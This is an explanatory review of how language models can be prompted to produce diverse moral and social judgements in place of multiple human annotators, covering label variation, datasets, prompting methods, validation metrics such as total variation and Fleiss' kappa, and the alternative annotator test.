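# Prompting language models for diverse moral and social viewpoints in place of several human annotators

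## Why several people label the same item, and what prompting would replace

Data annotation means labelling examples so that developers can train or test a computer model on them. A person who assigns labels is called an annotator, or rater. One careful annotator is nearly enough to settle whether a photograph shows a bird, but attentive people disagree on moral and social questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, an email is rude, or a man may refuse his brother a loan. Researchers who build datasets of such judgements therefore ask several people to label each item, which is slow and expensive across thousands of items.

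Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, may offer a shortcut. They are trained on text by many authors who disagree with one another. In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked how much of that diversity a researcher can recover from a single model by choosing the wording of the instruction, or prompt. A synthetic label is one that a model produces in place of a human annotator. Whether synthetic labels can reproduce the spread of human judgement depends on what that spread consists of and which part of it a researcher needs.

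### From several answers to one label

A team typically writes guidelines, recruits annotators through an online marketplace such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, and shows each item to a few of them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual number at three to five. The team then reduces the answers to one "gold" label by taking a majority vote, averaging them, or letting an expert decide.

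Suppose ten raters read about a man with savings who refuses to lend his brother money for rent, because the brother never repaid an earlier loan. Six call the refusal acceptable and four call it unacceptable. A majority vote records "acceptable", just as it would if all ten had agreed. The vote is also unstable in small panels. If 60% of a large population would call the refusal acceptable, a random panel of five will have an "unacceptable" majority about 32% of the time.

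Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well the majority label represents individual annotators. In a dataset of emotions in text, 27 of the 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority on what counts as disgust (below 0.3 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In a sentiment dataset, White annotators agreed with the majority more than Black annotators did, 0.42 against 0.37 on average, while gender and politics made no significant difference. The variation within each racial group was several times larger than that gap, so race explains only a little of who was outvoted. Some of the outvoted annotators may have been careless.

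Later users can study the disagreement only if the dataset's makers publish it. Many release only the majority label. Some add the share of annotators who chose each label, some release every annotator's labels anonymously, and a few also include the annotators' backgrounds. Researchers need at least the shares to check a model against a 60–40 split, and they need the backgrounds to check whether it can answer as a 60-year-old woman.

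### Disagreement as information

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the field the term "label variation" for differences between annotators that come from ambiguous items or different views rather than from mistakes. Plank avoids the word "disagreement", which implies that opposing answers cannot both be valid. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran had already acted on a similar idea in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), modelling each annotator's judgements separately to keep minority views that a majority vote discards.

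Only some dissenting labels deserve that care. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three causes of disagreement: mistakes, ambiguous wording and differences in values. All three could be present among the four raters who objected to the refusal. One may have misread the story and thought the man owed the money, which calls for better quality control. Another may have taken "acceptable" to mean "kind", which calls for a clearer question. The other two may believe that family comes before money, and neither retraining nor rewording should remove that disagreement. A majority vote treats all four alike. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to tell apart, since clarifying a word like "acceptable" already means taking a side.

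The variation in a dataset's labels also depends on its annotation guidelines. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, where annotators give their own view, from prescriptive ones, where they apply a single written standard whatever they think of it. Descriptive labelling works like a survey, while prescriptive labelling suits a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy.

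Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had an agreement score of 0.20. The second was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines, and scored 0.78. The third was asked the same question as the second, but with only a short definition, and scored 0.15. The detailed guidelines, rather than the wording of the question, therefore produced the agreement.

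Under prescriptive guidelines, a 60–40 split among annotators is a problem to fix. Prompting a model for many viewpoints therefore makes sense only as a replacement for descriptive labelling, and a fair comparison requires giving the model the same question the annotators answered.

### The datasets that recur

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Social-Chem-101, a dataset of 292,000 short rules of thumb such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Crowd workers wrote the rules in response to 104,000 everyday situations and labelled them on 12 dimensions, including how many people would probably agree. Most rules have labels from a single annotator. Only 400 have 50 labels each, from a pool of 100 people in the United States, according to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025).

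*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations across four tasks from 1,484 annotators who match the US population by sex, age and race. In the two tasks relevant here, annotators rated from 1 to 5 how offensive a Reddit comment is (about nine ratings per comment) and how polite an email is (about seven per email).

DICES consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, from raters in the US and India. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the US, though Aroyo and colleagues later discarded 19 of these raters for poor work. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate people, reprints an item in which a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to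 talk to it. Raters answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether the reply is unsafe for any reason.

The fourth source is r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 626,714 of these verdicts on 32,766 stories, with a median of eight per story. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) built a later set of 1,618 dilemmas and relabeled "not the asshole" as "acceptable" and "you're the asshole" as "unacceptable".

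These verdicts are free and plentiful, but the voters can see one another's verdicts. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the story to make the votes more independent, but that may not be enough. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the forum twice. People who saw how the forum had split before judging again changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, against 5.3% for those who saw nothing about the split. A 60–40 split on Reddit therefore probably differs slightly from the split the same people would produce if they judged independently.

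Paid labels avoid that problem but cost money. Pei and Jurgens paid $12 an hour, and the median time for 50 comments was 13 minutes, or about five cents a label before platform fees. At that rate, all the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN cost under $700, while fifty labels for every rule in Social-Chem-101 would cost about $760,000. Recruitment can be a bigger obstacle than money. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fallback to Frontline* that it can be impossible to recruit enough members of small or hard-to-reach groups.

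### Four things a model might replace

A researcher who hopes to avoid that expense has to decide what the model should replace, because the ten verdicts on the brother's loan contain several different things.

The range of views includes the raters' reasons as well as their verdicts. Of the six raters who accepted the refusal, some may think that a broken promise cancels the duty to lend, and others that adults never owe their siblings money. Of those who objected, some may cite family duty and others the danger that the brother will lose his home. Viewpoint coverage is the number of these distinct positions and reasons that appear in a model's outputs, regardless of how often each appears. A model that cites family duty in only one of a hundred answers still covers that reason.

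Matching the proportions of human verdicts is a stricter test than producing both verdicts. Distributional alignment is how closely the model's split matches the human one, and Russo and colleagues measure it as the difference between the two proportions of "acceptable" verdicts. If a model returns "acceptable" nine times in ten, its proportion differs from the human one by 0.3, even though both verdicts appear.

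Amin and colleagues instead aim to estimate the average judgement that all members of a group would give. If "acceptable" is scored as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0, the ten raters average 0.6. For a yes-or-no question scored this way, the average equals the share who answer yes. On a five-point scale, the average doesn't determine the share who chose each answer, since an average of 3 could come from ten people who all chose 3 or from five who chose 1 and five who chose 5. A model can therefore estimate the average perfectly without showing whether the group disagrees.

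The last target is an individual's answer, such as what the seventh rater chose. A model that returns "acceptable" for everybody is right six times in ten but shows no variety. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, favour predicting individual answers because correct ones add up to the right shares for any group, whereas the shares alone do not show who dissents or why. However, in work cited in Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey *Beyond Consensus*, annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. This inconsistency limits how well any method can predict their answers.

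### Six ways to ask

The kind of model matters for all of these methods. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. They then train it further to follow instructions and satisfy users, producing an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot. Given the loan story and the words "One reader thought this was", a base model supplies a likely next word. An instruction-tuned model can follow a direct request to answer as somebody else, which is why Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) chose such models in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*.

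| Method | One-line prompt, after the loan story | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | "Is the refusal acceptable or unacceptable?" (sent ten times) | Shares |
| Answer probabilities | "The refusal is" (then read the probability of "acceptable") | Shares |
| List of opinions | "Give as many different opinions on the refusal as you can, with reasons." | Range of views |
| Persona | "You are a 62-year-old woman with a college degree. Is the refusal acceptable?" | One person's answer or, pooled, the shares |
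| Value profile | "This rater puts family duty before money. Would they call the refusal acceptable?" | One person's answer |
| Perspective-taking | "What percentage of women over 60 would call the refusal acceptable?" | A group's average |

A model usually picks its words partly at random, and repeated sampling relies on this. Russo and colleagues sent each dilemma to the model once for every human verdict they had, so that each call took the place of one annotator.

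Reading the answer probabilities also avoids the repeated calls. Before a model outputs a word, it computes a probability for each candidate, and a researcher with access to these probabilities can treat them as the shares of people who would pick each label. Beck and colleagues obtained them by appending each possible label to the prompt and comparing the likelihoods, though they kept only the most likely label. Lourie and colleagues observe that a probability of 0.5 is ambiguous, since it could mean an even chance that everyone picks the label or certainty that half of people do.

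Asking a language model for a list of opinions replaces the whole panel with a single request and removes the work of recruiting annotators from varied backgrounds. Hayati and colleagues asked for as many opinions as possible "from different people", each with a stance, an explanation and the criteria behind it. Such a list doesn't show how many people hold each opinion.

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a described person or group. When the description consists of attributes such as age, gender, race or education, the method is called demographic prompting. It would spare researchers from recruiting members of every group, and Beck and colleagues add that it avoids collecting private details from real annotators. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, wrote some personas for single annotators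 and others for whole groups.

Value profiles still require human raters. A profile describes what a rater cares about, and can be used instead of demographic attributes or alongside them. Sorensen and colleagues had a model write each profile from a sample of the rater's existing ratings. A second model then predicted the rater's remaining answers. Each rater therefore has to label fewer items, and different raters don't have to label the same ones.

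Perspective-taking means estimating how a group would judge an item, without answering as a member of it. Amin and colleagues asked models questions such as what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and gave them no human labels. One call returns a figure that would otherwise require a panel of people from the group. In the toxicity data they used, that panel had at least 50 people for each comment.

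## How synthetic labels are validated against human raters

To test whether a prompt works, researchers collect human ratings for a sample of items and measure how far the model's labels for the same items differ from them. Their conclusion about the prompt depends heavily on which measure they use.

### Five measures

The correlation of item means is a common choice. The researcher averages the human ratings for each item, does the same for the model, and computes

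r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are the human and model averages for one item, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all items. Suppose people give three stories average acceptability ratings of 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, while the model gives 3, 3.5 and 4.5. The correlation is 0.98, where 1 is perfect, although the model rated every story as more acceptable than people did. A high correlation means that the model ranks and spaces the items much as people do. It says nothing about the overall level or about how much the raters disagreed.

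For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest measure is the absolute difference in the share of one answer. On the brother's loan, for example, 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers gave the same verdict, a difference of 0.3. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, add up the differences for both answers and halve the total, which also gives 0.3. The same calculation works for three or more answers, where statisticians call it the total variation distance. It equals the share of answers in one distribution that would have to change to match the other.

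A model that always gives the majority answer is a useful baseline. Its answers show no variety, but it can look fairly accurate where people mostly agree. On the loan story it would be off by 0.4. In the datasets Lu and colleagues used for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, on average 76%, 75% and 83% of annotators chose the majority label, so the model would be off by only 0.24, 0.25 and 0.17.

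Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each answer. With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when they split evenly. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 and a 90–10 split 0.47, so the model's answers to the loan story are too concentrated. But a 40–60 split also has an entropy of 0.97, so entropy can't detect when a model favors the answer that most human raters rejected.

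Agreement coefficients correct for the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). P is the proportion of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over items, and Pₑ is the proportion that would agree if raters picked labels at random, using each label as often as it appears in the data overall. Suppose three raters judge four stories. They all accept two, all reject one, and split two to one in favour of accepting the last. P is (1 + 1 + 1 + ⅓) / 4, or 0.83. Eight of the twelve labels are "acceptable", so Pₑ is (⅔)² + (⅓)², or 0.56, and kappa is about 0.63.

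Agreement between human raters, measured by kappa, varies so much between tasks that a model's kappa means little without the human kappa for the same task. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five labels per item from professional annotators who had detailed guidelines. The annotators' kappa was 0.39 for a medical privacy task and 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios. A panel of models with a kappa of 0.7 would agree too much to match the annotators on the privacy task and too little to match them on the billing task.

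On an ordered scale, it also matters how far the model's ratings are from the human ones. If everyone rates a comment 1, a model that always answers 2 is closer than one that always answers 5, yet the total variation distance is 1 in both cases. Earth Mover's Distance also counts how many steps along the scale ratings would have to move for the two distributions to match. It is calculated by comparing the shares of human and model ratings at or below each point of the scale, then adding up the absolute differences. Dividing this distance by its largest possible value (4 on a five-point scale) and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, where 1 means the distributions are identical.

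*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), which tests demographic prompting on 23 models, gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. From least to most offensive, the counts were (0, 2, 2, 0, 0) for men and (2, 0, 1, 0, 1) for women. If the five points are scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both groups average 0.375.

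| Share of ratings at or below | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Women | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gaps add up to a distance of 1.0, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

A model can beat that similarity without any information about the raters. A flat prediction, with 20% on each point of the scale, is at a distance of 0.6 from the women's ratings and has a similarity of 0.85, which makes it closer to them than the men's real ratings are. Occhipinti and colleagues warn that spread-out predictions tend to score better against spread-out human ratings, whether or not the model has captured the group's views. They therefore also check whether the model's most likely answer is the group's most common one.

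### How much two human panels differ

The human shares are estimates, because a different panel would have voted a little differently. If a population is evenly split on an item and 32 people rate it, the standard deviation of the share who say "acceptable" is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 0.088. The difference between two such panels has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.125, and its average size is about 0.8 times that, or 10 percentage points. A model that misses the human share by an average of 10 points on such items therefore predicts it about as well as a second panel would.

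If people are evenly split on a story, two panels of eight raters, the median number of verdicts per story in *Scruples*, will differ by about 20 percentage points on average. The difference shrinks with larger panels and greater agreement, to about 6 points for panels of 32 and a 90–10 split. Russo and colleagues found that models align with people on high-consensus dilemmas but not on contested ones. Sampling noise alone would produce some of that pattern, so measuring the real gap between models and people requires comparing it with the gap between two human panels.

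For correlations, researchers can get a human baseline by splitting their existing raters into groups. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) randomly split the respondents to a 2026 survey in half 1,000 times. The mean answers of the two halves correlated at 0.98 across questions, so noise in the human data can't explain why a model with no extra training reached only 0.71.

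For ideology, by contrast, the two halves of the sample correlated at only 0.35, while a model fine-tuned on 2024 data reached 0.47 against one half. This doesn't mean the model represents people's views better than a human sample, because a prediction has no sampling noise of its own and so can track a noisy half-sample more closely than the other half does. Two formulas correct for this noise. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full sample is roughly 2r / (1 + r), and the square root of the reliability is the highest correlation to expect from a perfect prediction. For ideology, the reliability is 0.52 and the ceiling is 0.72.

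Studies define the ceiling differently. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a comparison of how people and models understand abstract concepts, uses the correlation between two full panels. In the ideology example, that ceiling would be 0.52, low enough for a good model to look superhuman. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the square root of that correlation and adds a second reference point based on how well one rater predicts the others. The square root seems the better choice for a model that outputs a single estimate.

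A lower bound for judging performance is as useful as an upper bound. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, recommends adding three to five simple statistical baselines to any benchmark. If a leaderboard compares language models only with one another, they could all be doing worse than a method that uses no language model.

### Reading, sampling or stating the shares

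A model's score also depends on how the researcher gets a distribution of answers from it. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three methods on the same questions. In the first, the researcher reads the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. In the second, the model writes 30 answers in sequence, as if 30 members of the group were replying. In the third, the model states the percentages, such as 25% for A and 20% for B.

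The questions came from US opinion surveys, international surveys and a new set of ratings in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. The prompts asked for the answers of a group such as Democrats or women, and some also included the group's real answers to five similar questions. The scores below are average total variation distances, so lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Answer probabilities | Probabilities after rescaling |
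|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

The raw answer probabilities scored worse than giving every answer equal probability, which scores 0.363. They put nearly all the weight on one or two answers. Making them less extreme greatly improved the two GPT models' scores but barely helped Llama's. Repeated sampling probably has the same weakness, since a model that replies with a single letter draws from the same probabilities each time.

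Every model was most accurate when it stated percentages directly. Meister and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between stating percentages and sampling answers the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Claude Opus stated the most accurate percentages, but its error was 44% higher when it wrote out 30 answers. Some of that error is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

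A simpler experiment rules out ignorance of public opinion as the explanation. The researchers told a model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to flip the coin. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were far from the stated bias, but it came much closer when it wrote out a sequence of flips or stated the percentages. The researchers suggest having the model state the percentages and using an ordinary program to make the random draws.

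Even the best scores are modest. Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess how each group had answered the US survey and book questions. The workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. People are known to be poor at guessing the views of the opposing party, and such guesses are too unreliable to base a social survey on. These models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions weren't moral dilemmas, so the ranking of the methods is a better guide than the scores.

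Another problem with answer probabilities is that instruction-tuned models may not write the answer they rated most likely. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-word probabilities with full replies and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresent the replies. It raised particular concern about sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-word probabilities to changes in the questions. Only one of the models tested, Mistral, was equally robust on both. A study that uses probabilities should therefore check a sample of written replies, particularly if its questions are about morality.

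Sampling written replies is also an imperfect substitute, because their variety depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), which collected ten answers to each text at each of four temperatures, stresses that people disagree because their perceptions and cultures differ, while a higher temperature only makes the output more random. A researcher could raise the temperature until the model's entropy matched the human figure without adding any human viewpoint.

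### Agreement among models and agreement among people

Some teams have no human labels, so they check whether several models agree. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) tested this shortcut on YouTube comments about emigration from Nepal. Three native speakers labelled 300 comments for their stance on migration, main motive, values and emotion, or marked them as expressing no view on migration. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the same comments.

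| Who labelled the comments, and how | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Three native speakers | 0.55 |
| Three models, 20 to 50 comments at a time in a chat window | 0.17 |
| Three models, one comment at a time | 0.72 |
| Three models, one at a time, with "no view" allowed | 0.65 |

Agreement among the models rose from 0.17 to 0.72 with the same instructions and models. Batching may not be the only cause, because the chat window and the one-at-a-time setup also differed in several other ways, including the output format. Poor agreement among models can therefore come from the procedure rather than from an inability to do the task.

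High agreement between the models did not make their labels trustworthy. The native speakers judged that 116 of the 300 comments expressed no view on migration, but the models had to assign a view to every comment, and they often assigned the same one. Against the human labels, they scored only 0.47 to 0.50 on macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally and has a maximum of 1. Allowing "no view" as a label raised the scores to between 0.67 and 0.75, but all three models still classed a question about how much people can save abroad as favouring migration.

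Nyachhyon and colleagues also scored each native speaker against the other two, and did the same for the models. The speakers averaged 0.75, and the models ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 when they could answer "no view". But this comparison leaves out every label on which the other two speakers disagreed, and those are the cases that matter for label variation. On comments that expressed a view, agreement among the speakers had a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.59 among the models. The models were therefore as accurate as a person on the easy comments, but varied less than people did on comments with several plausible readings.

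### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures sets a threshold for how good synthetic labels must be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a pass mark based on a human annotator's performance. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person set aside. (For numerical ratings, use the typical size of the error.)
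3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, since replacing an expert saves more.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests.
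6. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the model does at least as well as a crowd worker on 80% of items, and the worker does at least as well as the model on 85%. The model needs to beat 75%, which is 10 points below the worker's rate, so it passes if there are enough items to rule out luck. To replace people, a model has to agree with the rest of the panel nearly as well as a typical member does.

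Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets, none of which consisted of moral verdicts. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. When the task was to rate whether summaries were factually consistent, 89% of items had a majority rating of 5, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest addressing this weakness by giving rarer ratings more weight.

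The test has a more basic problem when label variation matters, because a model does best by always giving the majority label. Six of the ten raters of the loan story answered "acceptable". A model that gives the same answer ties with each of those six and beats each of the four who disagree, because six of the remaining nine raters side with the model and only three with the dissenter. Calderon and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Their test is a sound way to justify replacing people whose labels would be combined by majority vote, but it cannot justify replacing a panel meant to capture disagreement. For such tasks, they recommend other methods or giving extra weight to minority annotators.

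The test also requires the same annotators to label all the items, which Reddit users, for example, do not do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin, by default 10% of the existing disagreement. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed with step-by-step reasoning prompts, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each.

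The datasets included *Scruples* and the smaller part of DICES, a set of chatbot safety conversations. On *Scruples*, replacing a human label with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.45. That increase is useful for getting one clean label per story but is a problem for anyone studying the disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter variant that also fails a model for raising agreement too much. They tried this variant only in simulations, but its margin on *Scruples* would be about 0.06, so a rise of 0.07 would probably fail.

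Four models passed the test on DICES when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they ran it separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Human agreement on DICES is 0.20, the lowest level at which they recommend using the test. When agreement is below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass.

### Items the model may have seen

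All these comparisons rely on the items being new to the model. That is doubtful for the best-known datasets, which have been public for years. On r/AmITheAsshole, the verdicts appear below the stories, so a model trained on web pages may have both in its training data. It could then reproduce a 60–40 split from memory but fail to predict the split on a new story. Calderon and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results. Most of their datasets were recent and little known, and one was available only on request, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

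*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the best achievable score, or ceiling, and the other to grade the model. It treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling is too low, the test labels have leaked, or the model and the ceiling were measured differently. This check misses a model that has memorized some of the items but still scores below the ceiling.

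The safest way to validate synthetic labels is to predict answers that human raters haven't given yet. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* describes itself as a preregistered, prospective validation, meaning that the researchers commit to their analysis in advance and test the predictions on new responses. The same approach would work for moral verdicts, with newly written stories and a fresh panel, but it would bring back some of the cost that synthetic labels were meant to avoid.

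## Experiments in which models and people list viewpoints

In a paper posted in 2023 and revised in 2024, Hayati and colleagues had GPT-4 and crowd workers list opinions on the same statements. They concluded that the model was roughly on par with people in how many different considerations it listed. This result doesn't establish that GPT-4 listed the considerations people actually have, but later studies have tested that more directly.

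### Criteria-based prompting and step-by-step recall

Debaters often frame a case around one idea, such as creativity or power. Hayati and colleagues call the words for these ideas criteria. Their criteria-based prompt asks for a stance (agree or disagree), a reason and a few criteria for each opinion. It also includes one completed example, with five opinions on each side of a different statement. The control condition, free-form prompting, leaves out the criteria.

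A second technique, step-by-step recall, measures how many different opinions the model can produce. The model first writes one opinion without an example. That opinion sets the format, and the researchers then ask for 2 opinions, then 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20.

One statement, from Social-Chem-101, was "It's good to be a hard worker". Here are three opinions per side from GPT-4, reduced to their criteria, and three from a crowd worker.

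| Stance | GPT-4's criteria | The worker's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Productivity, success, goals | Hard work builds discipline |
| Agree | Fulfilment, achievement, self-esteem | It leads to personal growth |
| Agree | Resilience, determination, hardiness | Hard workers are more reliable |
| Disagree | Work-life balance, burnout, stress | Too much focus on work causes burnout |
| Disagree | Leisure, family, health | Working smart can beat working hard |
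| Disagree | Peace of mind, contentment, restfulness | The value of hard work depends on context |

GPT-4's three objections are much the same complaint, that work crowds out health and rest. The worker raised burnout once and made two other points. Yet GPT-4's objections contain nine criteria words, so counting criteria could make them seem more varied than the worker's.

To limit double counting, Hayati and colleagues had GPT-4 merge criteria with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "happiness", and counted the resulting groups. Two people inspected 1,159 groups and judged that about 81% contained words with similar meanings.

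### What the models produced

The first experiment compared the two prompts on semantic diversity. A program turns each reason into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between every pair of reasons about the same statement. A higher average means the reasons differ more in content. The debate claims came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

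| Model | Social norms, free-form | Social norms, criteria | Debate claims, free-form | Debate claims, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 with no example | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

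Asking for criteria helped the weaker models most and made almost no difference to GPT-4. Asking for them without a finished example lowered GPT-4's score on both datasets, and Hayati and colleagues suspect that this confuses the model. GPT-4 also listed fewer opinions without the example, an average of 6.8 compared with 9.9. The example helped GPT-4 far more than the criteria did, raising its free-form score on social norms from 0.32 to 0.39.

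Human judges saw little benefit either. Crowd workers compared pairs of lists from GPT-3.5 and picked the more diverse one. They chose the criteria-based list for 58% of the social norms when the opinions agreed with the statement and 60% when they disagreed. For the debate claims, they chose it 37% and 53% of the time, respectively. With only 50 norms and 30 claims, none of these results is far from chance.

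In the recall experiment, GPT-4 produced a median of 8 distinct criteria for agreeing with a social norm and 7 for disagreeing. For debate claims, the median was 7 on each side. For arguments about whether a post is hate speech, the medians were lower, at 4 for "hate" and 5 for "not hate". For one-sentence continuations of a story, the median was 20.

Hayati and colleagues conclude that a model finds more perspectives when a task is more subjective. But part of the difference comes from how they counted, because all 20 story continuations are included in one total, while 20 opinions on a norm are divided between two stances. They also describe a saturation point, beyond which the model produces no new views, but concede that some curves may not have levelled off by 20 opinions.

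### The comparison with crowd workers

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote opinions about 100 of the social norms and 67 debate claims. GPT-4 extracted criteria from these opinions and grouped them as before. The table shows the average number of distinct criteria per statement.

| Opinions | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a social norm | 9.17 | 8.14 |
| Disagreeing with a social norm | 10.04 | 7.91 |
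| Agreeing with a debate claim | 10.56 | 7.86 |
| Disagreeing with a debate claim | 11.00 | 8.30 |

The human figure is higher in every row. But Hayati and colleagues also report that one person usually lists fewer distinct criteria than GPT-4, and that two people match it. Both findings can be true if each human figure combines the criteria of several workers, and the recruitment numbers imply that it combines three workers' criteria. Workers handled statements in batches of five, so the 100 norms made 20 batches, which would require 60 people at three per batch. The paper's demographic tables list 60 participants for the norms. The debate claims made 14 batches, which would require 42 people, and the tables list 42.

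The number of people needed to match GPT-4 also depends on how much the workers and the model were asked to write. Workers had to give at least three opinions per stance, with a bonus for more. The base pay was $2 for five statements, or less than seven cents an opinion. GPT-4 was asked for up to 20 opinions, usually ten per stance. A worker who stops at three will rarely offer as many criteria as a model that writes ten, and three such workers will write about as much as the model. The experiment shows that GPT-4 is a cheap source of many opinions, but it didn't test how many views one well-paid, patient person could list.

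GPT-4's role in the scoring is another weakness, because it wrote its own criteria as part of the task but had to infer the workers' criteria from their sentences. The two counts therefore come from different procedures. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that even state-of-the-art models overestimate how many viewpoints a set of arguments contains. That error would inflate both columns of the table, though perhaps by different amounts.

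Hayati and colleagues banned AI tools and reviewed the human responses by hand, but one example suggests that some poor or machine-written answers got through. The paper prints three human opinions that supposedly agree with the claim that a child's struggles in grade school are virtually always the parents' fault. All three argue against it, pointing to learning differences, poverty and undiagnosed dyslexia. They also have the headings and polished style of a chatbot's answer.

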